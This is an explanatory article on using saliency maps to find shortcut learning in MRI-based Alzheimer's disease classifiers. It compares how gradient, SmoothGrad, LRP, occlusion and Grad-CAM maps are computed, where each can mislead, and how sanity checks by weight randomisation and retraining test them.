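# Using saliency maps to find failures in brain-scan classifiers

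## Brain scans, saliency maps and the kinds of failure

Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, trained a neural network to distinguish the brain scans of 128 people with Alzheimer's disease from those of 290 healthy controls. When they mapped which parts of the unprocessed scans had most influenced the output, the map highlighted the scalp and skull.

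A map of this kind is called a saliency map, heatmap or attribution map. It is an image the size of the scan that gives each point a score, called its relevance, for how much it influenced the network's output. Researchers compute saliency maps because nobody can read a decision rule from the large table of numbers that makes up a trained network, and because a network can perform well for a bad reason. For example, Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and isn't diagnosed from the scalp, so a map that highlights the scalp is grounds for suspicion, though proving that something is wrong takes much more work.

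### What a scan contains

The standard structural brain scan is the T1-weighted MRI, a three-dimensional grid of voxels (the equivalent of pixels), each with one brightness value. The scans in the Alzheimer's study measured 176 by 224 by 256 one-millimetre voxels, or about ten million values per head. White matter appears bright, grey matter darker, and the fluid around and inside the brain nearly black, which makes shrinkage easy to see. As the brain shrinks, the fluid-filled ventricles in the middle widen and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, gets smaller.

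But the scanner images the whole head, so the picture also contains bright scalp fat, the mostly dark skull, the eyes, the muscles of the face and upper neck, and a margin of air with faint noise. A head CT, which measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, shows much the same anatomy, but bone is the brightest thing in the image and the brain occupies a narrow band of greys. Hospitals scan adults with CT more often than with MRI, but most machine learning studies of brain disease use MRI, and most of what researchers know about saliency maps of the brain comes from MRI studies.

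Before training, a research group usually puts its scans through a series of corrections.

- Bias-field correction removes a slow drift in brightness across the image, which an uneven magnetic field causes and which makes the same tissue look lighter in one place than in another.
- Registration lines the scan up with a template brain. Linear registration moves and scales the whole head; nonlinear registration also deforms it locally. Either way the program has to compute new voxel values by interpolating between old ones.
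- Skull stripping sets everything outside the brain to zero. A program estimates a brain mask $m$, which is 1 in the brain and 0 elsewhere, and multiplies the scan $x$ by it, so that each voxel $v$ becomes $m_v x_v$.
- Intensity scaling is necessary because MRI brightness has no fixed unit. *Deep convolutional neural networks for brain image analysis on magnetic resonance imaging* (2017) lists two common ways: matching each scan's histogram to a reference, or shifting and scaling its values to zero mean and unit variance.

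Each preprocessing step removes one source of irrelevant variation and may add another. Tinauer and colleagues point out that skull stripping creates an artificial edge where the brain meets pure black, that registration leaves traces of interpolation, and that a network can pick up either.

### From volume to diagnosis

A convolutional network turns those ten million numbers into two. The one in the Alzheimer's study is small enough to follow. Its first layer slides a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 weights across the scan. At every position it multiplies the 27 voxels under the cube by the weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. Eight such cubes, each with its own weights, give eight new volumes, and each of these is bright wherever some local pattern occurs, for instance a boundary between dark and light. The next layer does the same in steps of two voxels, which halves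 the grid in every direction. Four such pairs of layers leave a grid of 11 × 14 × 16 positions. A layer of 16 units then takes weighted sums over everything that remains, and a final layer produces one score for Alzheimer's disease, $z_A$, and one for control, $z_C$. The softmax function converts them into a probability:

$$p(\text{Alzheimer's}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_C}}$$

Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label. The label is the only information about disease used in training. The calculation has no built-in distinction between hippocampus and scalp voxels, and any pattern that separates the two groups of scans will lower the training error. Nearly all of this network's 0.3 million weights are in the 16-unit layer, which has separate weights for every position, so the same edge can affect the output differently at the crown of the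 head and at the temples.

Papers often describe the result as a network "attending to" a structure. The phrase means that the output depends on that structure, and is unrelated to the attention layers in some networks.

Other designs use only part of the head. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019) found 32 studies that had trained convolutional networks directly on structural MRI, and sorted them by input: single slices, small three-dimensional patches, a preselected region such as the hippocampus, or the full volume. A network that receives only the hippocampus cannot use the scalp, but it can still use any effects of the scanner on the hippocampal voxels. Of the 32 studies, 25 reported results on distinguishing patients from healthy controls, a task that Wen and colleagues say has limited clinical relevance.

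Most of this work draws on one dataset, from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public-private partnership that began in 2003. According to *Alzheimer's clinical research data via R packages*, ADNI aimed to test whether MRI, other biological markers and clinical assessment together can measure the progression of early disease. In October 2024 it held data on 5,396 participants, aged 55 to 90 at entry, from 105 centres in the United States and Canada, according to *Encoding Discordance in the Alzheimer's Disease A/T/N Framework*. The data are public, but researchers must apply to a committee and accept a data use agreement before they get the scans, as *The spectrum of data sharing policies in neuroimaging data repositories* describes.

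Participants in ADNI come back every six to twelve months, so one person contributes several scans. If some of them are in the training set and others in the test set, the network can score well by recognizing people it was trained on. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which this mistake alone raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, and they judged that more than half of the papers they surveyed might have let test data leak into training in this way or a similar one. Sharing a dataset can also make a spurious result look replicated. If the ADNI scans contain some regularity that has nothing to do with Alzheimer's disease, the networks in dozens of papers can learn it independently.

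### Artefacts, confounders and shortcuts

An artefact is an image feature that comes from acquisition or preprocessing rather than anatomy. A confounder is a variable, such as the patient's age or hospital, that is associated with both the diagnosis and the image's appearance. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data for reasons other than the disease.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) retells a chest X-ray case in which all of them appear. A network detected pneumonia well at the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly at new ones. It was identifying the hospital with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The hospital was the confounder, and the token was an artefact that the network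 used as a shortcut.

Artefacts and shortcuts can occur separately. Suppose the patients in a study are ten years older than the controls. Brains shrink with age, so general shrinkage will predict the label partly for a reason other than the disease. A network that separates the groups by this shrinkage is taking a shortcut, even though the shrinkage is real anatomy and not an artefact. This is why Tinauer's group matched patients and controls for age (the averages were 71.9 and 71.3 years). A patch of uneven brightness that occurs equally often in both groups is an artefact, but it doesn't help predict the label.

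Reliance on a shortcut is also called the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see, and found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Hans was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture as the taps reached the right number.

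The best-known machine version also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, studied an image classifier that had excellent test scores on horses. Its saliency maps concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag that nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened the evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from car to horse. Pfungst had removed the cue and seen the performance collapse, but he never managed to produce a wrong answer on demand by supplying the cue.

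### Right answers from the wrong structure

A prediction can be right or wrong, and the network can base it on a structure that the disease affects or on something else, which gives four cases.

| | Output depended on a disease-related structure | Output depended on something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | Sound decision: the network classes a patient as a patient because the hippocampus has shrunk | Hidden failure: the network classes a patient as a patient because of the scanner's noise pattern |
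| **Prediction wrong** | Ordinary error: a healthy person has unusually large ventricles, and the network classes them as a patient | Exposed failure: a healthy person goes through the scanner that most patients used, and the network classes them as a patient |

A correct prediction based on the wrong structure is the dangerous failure, because it raises the classifier's score and so stays hidden. Both kinds of wrong prediction show up in the error rate, so someone will eventually investigate them.

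Test accuracy can completely fail to reveal this kind of failure. Suppose 90% of the patients in a dataset were scanned on scanner A and 90% of the controls on scanner B, and a network learns only to tell the scanners apart. If the scans are split randomly into training and test sets, the network will classify about 90% of the test scans correctly, because both sets have the same imbalance. At a clinic that has only scanner A, it will classify everyone as a patient. Its sensitivity (the share of patients classified as patients) will be 100%, its specificity (the share of controls classified as controls) will be zero, and its balanced accuracy (the mean of the two) will be 50%, the same as random guessing.

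Geirhos and colleagues tested a simple version of this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Their network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the shapes moved. A rule based on shape would also have fitted the training pictures, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures of the same kind can't show which of these rules a network has learned. An overfitted network, by contrast, memorises its training examples and fails on new ones from the same source, so a held-out test set catches the problem.

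An improvement in accuracy is just as ambiguous. In *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection*, skull stripping raised an MRI classifier's accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0%, which the paper attributes to removing noise contributed by the skull. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, interpret a similar gain as a sign that networks exploit the new outline that skull stripping creates.

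Testing on data from elsewhere helps, up to a point. Wen and colleagues trained on ADNI and tested on two other collections, and found that their networks held up on similar populations but did worse where the inclusion criteria or demographics differed. Such a drop might expose a shortcut, or it might only mean that the new patients were harder to diagnose. The test can also miss a shortcut. If every site runs the same skull-stripping program, the artificial edge will appear in the new hospital's scans too, and the score may hold. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 173 papers in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* and concluded that most current machine learning studies in medical imaging neither report nor test for shortcut learning.

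### When the map is wrong

Saliency maps could help find failures that a classifier's score hides, because they are meant to show which brain structures the classifier used. This only works if the map is accurate, and the calculation that produces it can give a misleading map even when the network is sound.

A map is faithful if it correctly shows what the network used. It is plausible if it agrees with what an expert expects to see. A map can have either property without the other. If a network relies on the edge of the brain mask but the map highlights the hippocampus, the map is plausible but unfaithful, and it falsely reassures the reviewer. If the network is sound but the map marks the skull, the reviewer may spend weeks looking for a fault that does not exist. The method helps find failures when the map is faithful, because a faithful map of a bad network looks implausible.

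It can be hard to tell from a saliency map alone whether the classifier's output depended on a marked area or the mapping method produced the mark by itself. *A Low-Cost Three-Dimensional DenseNet Neural Network for Alzheimer's Disease Early Discovery* describes maps that mostly marked areas of atrophy but sometimes marked skull bone or the space outside the head. The paper treats these stray marks as a debugging aid and recommends better preprocessing. That is good advice if the output did depend on those areas, but better preprocessing may not help if the marks came from the mapping method.

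Checking a map against medical knowledge does not settle whether it is faithful to the network either. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, tried to validate three mapping methods by measuring how far their maps overlapped with the regions that a large meta-analysis associates with the disease. They call the meta-analysis the ground truth. It may well be right about Alzheimer's disease, but it does not show which regions the network uses. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, explain that a classifier may reach its best performance using only a few regions, such as some in the medial temporal lobe. A faithful map of that classifier would leave many diseased regions unmarked and overlap poorly with the meta-analysis.

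A reviewer looking at a saliency map needs to know what the network used and whether that is a sign of disease. It is easy to answer one of these questions and believe one has answered both. The reviewer can answer the first by changing the input and observing the output, as with the source tag and the Ferrari. The second depends on facts about the patients and how their scans were collected and processed, which the reviewer cannot learn by probing the network.

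Textbook examples of shortcuts are easy to recognise. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which is clearly not part of the animal. Shortcuts are harder to recognise in brain scans because an unexpected region might instead be a sign of disease that radiologists have overlooked. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine one may want a system that improves on human judgement. Even the outline of the brain is hard to interpret, since it changes both when the brain shrinks and when the skull-stripping program cuts a healthy brain too tightly.

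## How the maps are computed and what each can show

Every method for computing a saliency map starts from a trained network with fixed weights, one scan, and one number the network computes from that scan, usually a class score before the softmax. A voxel's influence on that number can be defined in several ways, so two methods can rank the same voxels in opposite orders without either being wrong.

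A classifier with only three inputs is enough to show this. Let $h$ be the average brightness of the hippocampus, $s$ that of the skull and scalp, and $b$ that of the background, and let a positive score mean Alzheimer's disease:

$$f = -2h + 1s + 3b$$

The weight on $h$ is negative because dark fluid fills the space that a shrinking hippocampus leaves. A scan with $h = 0.4$, $s = 0.9$ and $b = 0$ has a score of −0.8 + 0.9 + 0 = 0.1, so the classifier diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. It does so only because of the skull, since the hippocampus alone gives −0.8. The table lists the relevance each method assigns. Grad-CAM is missing because it needs a convolutional layer, which this classifier lacks.

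| Method | Question it answers | Hippocampus | Skull | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much would the score change if this voxel became slightly brighter? | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | The same, averaged over noisy copies of the scan | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | How much does this voxel add to the score, compared with a voxel of value zero? | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | How does the score divide among the voxels? | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
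| LRP, positive contributions only | How does the score divide among the voxels that raise it? | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Occlusion with zero | How much does the score fall if this region is set to zero? | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

### The gradient and SmoothGrad

In a linear classifier like this one, the size of a weight shows how strongly the score responds to an input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks. A deep network isn't linear, but for small changes around a given scan $x_0$ its score $S$ behaves almost as if it were:

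$$S(x) \approx S(x_0) + \sum_v g_v\,(x_v - x_{0,v}), \qquad g_v = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_v}\right|_{x_0}$$

The software computes the derivatives $g_v$ by running the scan through the network once and then applying the chain rule backwards from the score to the voxels. Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the weights. One pass gives a derivative for each of the ten million voxels, and Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute value of each derivative as that voxel's relevance.

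The gradient can mark a black voxel, so it is the method that reveals the weight of 3 on the background. That weight contributed nothing to this diagnosis because the background is black. It is still a weakness in the classifier, since a scanner that produced a background of 0.3 would add 0.9 to the score, as much as the whole skull does here.

The gradient can also miss a region that mattered, a problem called saturation. Suppose the response to the skull levels off, so that the classifier uses $\min(s, 0.5)$ in place of $s$. At $s = 0.9$, a slight change in brightness has no effect, so the derivative is zero and the map leaves the skull blank, even though removing the skull would lower the score by 0.5.

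Raw gradient maps also tend to look like scattered speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the derivative for one pixel along a short path between two photographs that look identical to a person, and found that it fluctuated sharply. Their remedy is to add random noise to the scan, compute the gradient, repeat this $n$ times and take the average:

$$\hat{g}_v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_v(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

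The original SmoothGrad experiments produced good maps with the noise level $\sigma$ at 10–20% of the image's brightness range, and the maps changed little beyond 50 noisy copies. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) used a noise level of 10% and 20 copies, and found SmoothGrad more reliable on brain scans than Grad-CAM or LRP.

SmoothGrad can also mark black voxels, but black is the bottom of the brightness range, so about half of the random noise draws push a black voxel below any value that occurs in a real scan. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains after averaging to such out-of-range values, and in its experiment on SmoothGrad they accounted for as much as 12.6%. If a classifier recognises a scanner by the faint noise in the air around the head, added noise at 10% of the range may swamp that pattern. The averaged map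 then describes how the network behaves on much noisier scans than the one under review.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the voxel's own value:

$$R_v = x_v\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_v}$$

In a linear model, the products of each input and its weight add up to the score. In the example, they correctly show that the skull decided the diagnosis.

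The drawback of multiplying by the input is that a voxel with value zero gets zero relevance, however much the network depends on it. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, whose map will never highlight the ball. In brain scans, the air around the head is nearly black, and so is everything outside the brain mask after skull stripping. Background noise has values close to zero, so the map will show it faintly or not at all, even if the classifier relies on it. The fluid in the ventricles is also dark, so a network that correctly responds to enlarged ventricles may get a map that marks the tissue around them.

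Multiplying the gradient by the input can also move relevance from one structure to another. A network might detect the artificial edge left by skull stripping by subtracting the black voxel just outside the brain from the bright voxel just inside it. The gradient marks both voxels, with opposite signs. Gradient times input gives the outer voxel zero because its intensity is zero, so all the relevance lands on the cortex, and the network seems to rely on brain tissue when it relies on the brain mask. When Tinauer and colleagues mapped their networks for skull-stripped scans, the highest relevance was in the cortex or next to the boundary between brain and fluid. That location fits both a network that uses thinning cortex and one that uses the edge of the mask.

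This applies to voxels that are zero when they enter the network, and intensity scaling changes which voxels those are. Siegel and colleagues describe a pipeline that subtracts 232.55 from every voxel of the skull-stripped scan and divides by 414.41. A black voxel then enters the network as −0.56 and can receive relevance, while tissue with an original brightness of about 233 enters near zero and falls into the blind spot. Anyone reading such a map therefore needs to know how the scans were scaled.

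Zero is an arbitrary point of comparison. Siegel and colleagues object that a zero in a brain scan represents non-brain tissue or an acquisition artefact, not a meaningful alternative to the patient's anatomy. One can instead choose another baseline $x'$ and compute $(x_v - x'_v)\,\partial S/\partial x_v$. If the background in other patients' scans averages 0.3, using that as the baseline gives the background in the example a relevance of 3 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.9. This is as large as the skull's relevance but has the opposite sign, because an unusually clean background lowered this patient's score.

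### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to decompose a classifier's decision into contributions from single pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the score as the total relevance and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If unit $i$ has output $a_i$ and the weight from it to unit $j$ in the next layer is $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $c_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ and the basic rule is

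$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{kj}}\,R_j$$

At the last step, the units $i$ are the voxels. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, 2019) applied LRP to Alzheimer's classification from MRI and interpreted the result as each voxel's contribution to the outcome.

In the three-input example, the skull contributed 0.9 to a total of 0.1, so it receives 0.9/0.1 = 9 times the relevance of 0.1, which is 0.9. The factor of 9 reveals a numerical problem: when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the relevance explodes. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero:

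$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_k c_{kj}\right)}\,R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the skull gets 0.45 and the hippocampus −0.4. These add up to 0.05, which is only half of the score.

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that the basic LRP rule gives the same result as gradient times input in a network built from ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero). Most convolutional networks are built this way, so the basic rule usually has the same problems with black voxels and saturated responses, although Smilkov and colleagues mention LRP among the methods meant to overcome saturation.

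In practice, most brain studies use rules that treat positive contributions $c^+$ and negative contributions $c^-$ separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{c_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k c_{kj}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{c_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k c_{kj}^{-}}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \beta$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the $z^+$ rule, which keeps only positive contributions. The choice of $\beta$ changes the map considerably, even when the classifier and scan stay the same. In the example, the skull and hippocampus get 0.1 and 0 with $\beta = 0$, 0.2 and −0.1 with $\beta = 1$, and 0.5 and −0.4 with $\beta = 4$. *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity* uses $\beta = 4$ for its brain scans.

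The $z^+$ rule would show the skull clearly here, because the skull raised the score. It would leave out a skull that lowered the score, as might happen if most controls were scanned on a machine that makes the scalp brighter. In a deeper network, it also leaves out any voxel that raises the score indirectly, by suppressing a unit that lowers it.

LRP may also mark bright structures too strongly. Siegel and colleagues combined the epsilon rule in the last layer with either $z^+$ or $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in the convolutional layers. They suggest that the convolutional-layer rules pull relevance towards high-contrast boundaries and that extreme intensities amplify it, though they did not isolate the cause. If so, relevance on the scalp could partly reflect how bright scalp fat is. Two of their combinations used a "flat" rule in the first layer, which divides relevance equally among the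 voxels under a filter, whatever their brightness. This is one way for LRP to mark black voxels, though it blurs the map somewhat.

### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus proposed it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013): cover part of the image, run the classifier again and see how the output changes. For a patch $P$ filled with a constant value $q$,

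$$R_P = S(x) - S(x_{P \leftarrow q})$$

Researchers slide the patch across the scan, record the difference at each position and enlarge the resulting grid to the scan's size. With a cube 16 voxels wide, a scan of 160 × 240 × 256 voxels needs 2,400 runs if the cube moves 16 voxels at a time and 153,600 if it moves 4.

Occlusion removes the whole signal in a region, so it detects the saturated skull that the gradient missed. But filling the patch with zeros again misses black voxels, because a black patch on a black background changes nothing. Testing for reliance on background noise requires a different fill, such as noise from another scanner. Inside the head, filling with zeros creates a hard edge that may itself change the network's output.

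Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues also point out that a very small patch cannot cover a pattern, while a very large one no longer shows where the pattern was. They add that occlusion can miss a combination of voxels that no single patch covers. For example, if a classifier can recognise the scanner from the scalp on either side of the head, covering just one side leaves the score unchanged, so both sides get zero relevance. Covering the entire scalp at once would reveal the dependence.

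### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains the score in terms of a convolutional layer inside the network, usually the last one. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose that layer as the best compromise between spatial detail and complex features such as parts of objects. The volumes that the layer produces, one for each pattern it detects, are its channels $A^k$. The method averages the gradient of the score over all $N$ positions $u$ of a channel to get the channel's weight, adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero:

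$$g_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_u}, \qquad L_u = \max\!\left(0,\ \sum_k g_k A^k_u\right)$$

The map $L$ has the same resolution as the layer, and software enlarges it by interpolation to lay it over the scan. It shows roughly where the patterns that favour this class occur.

Grad-CAM's coarse resolution is a serious limitation in head scans. If a network halves a 160 × 240 × 256 scan four times, it leaves a grid of 10 × 15 × 16 cells. With one-millimetre voxels, each cell is a cube 16 mm across, containing 4,096 voxels. The cortex is only a few millimetres thick, so one cell at the side of the head can contain cortex, fluid, skull and scalp. Its value also depends on voxels beyond its borders, because the filters overlap. A network that relies on the scalp could therefore produce the same band of colour around the brain as one that relies on cortical shrinkage. Interpolation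 makes that band look smoother and more precise than the underlying data. Grad-CAM is more informative about a cue far from the brain, such as a mark in a corner of the volume, where a cell contains nothing else.

An earlier layer has smaller cells (4 mm after the resolution is halved twice) but detects simpler patterns. Siegel and colleagues question whether the last layer is the right place to look for signs of brain disease. A white matter lesion can be just a group of unusually bright voxels, unlike a cat, which is made of parts that are made of edges.

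Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions, which causes a separate problem in networks whose weights differ by position, like the one Tinauer's group used. If an edge raises the score at the crown of the head and lowers it equally at the temples, the average gradient for the channel that detects edges is zero, and Grad-CAM doesn't highlight the edge in either place. This can't happen in a network that averages each channel before classifying, because the gradient is then the same at every position.

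### From numbers to a picture

Whoever makes the map must first choose which score it explains. A network with two outputs classifies by the difference $z_A - z_C$, and a shortcut can enter through either output. The example classifier could be written with $z_A = -2h$ and $z_C = -s - 3b$ without changing any diagnosis. A map of $z_A$ would then mark only the hippocampus and show no sign of the shortcut. When Simonyan and colleagues generated images typical of a class, they avoided the softmax probability because it can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. For a two-way diagnosis, that dependence is a reason to include the other score. The safest choice is to map the difference, or both outputs.

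The next decision is how to show negative values. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a common color scheme in which red is evidence for the class, blue is evidence against it and zero is in the middle. In the example, this would give a red skull and a blue hippocampus. Absolute values would make them look almost equally important, and a map of positive values would show only the skull. The sign can be informative on real scans too. *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* describes correctly classified patients with positive relevance around the back of the ventricles and negative relevance around the front, even in areas with lesions, a difference that absolute values would have hidden.

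Smoothing makes a speckled map easier to read, but the result depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after it. Siegel and colleagues took absolute values first and then smoothed over 4 mm. If they had smoothed signed values, the positive and negative gradients on the two sides of an edge would have largely cancelled, and the map might not have shown that a network depended on the edge of the brain mask. Smoothing also spreads relevance across the few millimetres that separate skull from cortex.

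Thresholding a map removes weak relevance, so it can hide a shortcut whose relevance is weak at each voxel but spread over many. Siegel and colleagues kept only values above the 99th percentile. Suppose a scan of ten million voxels has 100,000 brain voxels with a relevance of 20 each, five million background voxels with a relevance of 1 each, and no relevance elsewhere. The background holds 71% of the total relevance, and a threshold at the 99th percentile deletes all of it. Showing only the voxels inside the brain mask would do the same, as would summarising the map by region with an atlas that has no region for scalp or air.

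Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme values can make the rest of a map look almost black, and they recommend capping values at the 99th percentile. If software scales each map's colours to its own maximum, though, a map with hardly any relevance looks as vivid as one with a great deal, so a reviewer can compare patients only if all their maps share one colour scale.

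## Testing a saliency method before using it on brain scans

A scan comes with no record of which voxels the network used, so a reviewer cannot check an individual saliency map against the truth. Researchers can test the method that made the map by applying it where they know part of the answer. The easiest test replaces the network's weights with random numbers and needs no training. Another test retrains the network from new starting weights, which takes a full training run per repeat. A third plants a signal in a known place, which requires a purpose-built task as well as training.

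### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map looks the same after everything the network learned has been erased, it can't help find faults in what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map with the trained weights, replaced weights with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. In one version they started at the output layer and worked down, keeping each layer randomised as they moved to the next. In another they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

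The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were made random, but the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however much of it was random. Guided backpropagation is the gradient method, except that the backward pass replaces negative values with zero at every ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of this kind closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no network. On a head scan, such a method would tend to outline the scalp, the cortex and the ventricles regardless of which features the network used.

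The test gives a less clear result for gradient times input. After randomisation, the bird in one of the test photographs was still recognisable in the map, and the absolute relevance values still ranked the pixels in a similar order. But the rank correlation between the signed values and those in the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The three-input classifier shows where the resemblance comes from. Gradient times input assigns each voxel a relevance of $x_v w_v$. If the weights are random and of similar size, the average of $|x_v w_v|$ is proportional to $x_v$, so the average map is a copy of the scan. The skull, at 0.9, gets 2.25 times the relevance of the hippocampus, at 0.4, and a black background gets zero. Adebayo and colleagues saw the effect most strongly in pictures with a zero background, and skull-stripped scans also have a zero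 background unless intensity scaling shifts it. Anyone running this test on brain scans should therefore compare signed values numerically, because two maps can both look like a brain even when their values are otherwise unrelated.

LRP has a similar weakness. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test on eight methods and found that the maps did change for every method that leaves the gradient unmodified in the backward pass.

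A second test by Adebayo and colleagues requires one training run. They shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. But for the network trained on random labels, guided backpropagation still produced a map with positive relevance across most of a handwritten digit, which an analyst could easily have accepted. The equivalent in medicine would be a map that neatly outlined the cortex even though the network had memorised random diagnoses.

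*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation. It argues that confounding factors affect the comparison between trained and random networks, and cites evidence that networks with random weights are already surprisingly capable. On tasks designed to remove these factors, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well. Failing a randomisation test is still a strong warning, but the result may depend partly on the task. Passing is weaker evidence, since a map can change from one wrong answer to another. Grad-CAM, for example, passes but did badly on brain scans with a known answer.

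### Retraining with new seeds

A seed determines a network's random starting weights. Training the same design on the same data with a new seed gives a second network, usually with about the same accuracy, and one can check whether the two networks produce similar saliency maps.

In 2019, Fabian Eitel and Kerstin Ritter tested how consistent saliency maps were across ten Alzheimer's classifiers trained on the same data. *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (2020) reports that LRP and guided backpropagation gave the most consistent maps. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) also ranks LRP as the most consistent and reports that the occlusion maps were about ten times as far apart as the other methods' maps. However, *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) lists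 gradient times input as the least consistent. The reviews may be using different measures, since the experiment compared both whole maps and scores for brain regions.

High consistency across the ten networks is a reason to trust LRP and guided backpropagation only if the networks used the same regions. A method that ignored the weights would give the same map for all ten even if they used different regions, and guided backpropagation comes close to ignoring the weights.

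Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, found that retrained networks may not. Their classifier received maps of grey matter probability, computed from T1-weighted MRI, in which atrophy appears as low values. After training, they searched for the smallest, smoothest region in which restoring the grey matter would make the network classify patients as healthy. A mask $m$ encoded the region, and the altered input was

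$$x'_v = m_v x_v + (1 - m_v)$$

so a voxel with $m_v = 1$ kept its value and one with $m_v = 0$ became pure grey matter. They summed each mask over 120 atlas regions and compared the sums by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for masks with no region in common.

| What differed between the two masks | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Two scans of one patient, same network | 0.94 |
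| Two patients, same network | 0.80 |
| Two networks trained on the same scans with different seeds | 0.69 |
| Two networks trained on different splits of the data | 0.65 |

Changing the seed altered the mask more than changing the patient did. This instability was not visible in the balanced accuracy on the test set, which stayed between 0.86 and 0.90 across the five data splits. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first two use masks fitted to a single scan under much stronger constraints and the last two use masks fitted to a whole group.

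A second measurement is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how the masks look. A mask fitted to one network could push that network's average probability of Alzheimer's disease below one in a million. When Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues applied it to a network trained with another seed, that network's average probability was still 0.82. Evidently, the area outside the mask contained enough evidence to keep the second network's probability high. The networks did have some regions in common, since a hippocampus and a parahippocampal gyrus were among the five most heavily masked regions for all five data splits. The putamen, the thalamus and some others were in the top five for only one split.

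If retrained networks use different regions, a faithful method must give them different maps, so the most consistent method in Eitel and Ritter's comparison could be the least faithful. But different maps don't prove that a method is faithful, because a noisy method also produces them. To find out whether the variation came from the networks or the method, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the data. Masks fitted to patients from ADNI and to patients from an Australian cohort had similarities of 0.89 to 0.99 for the same network, so the method was fairly stable.

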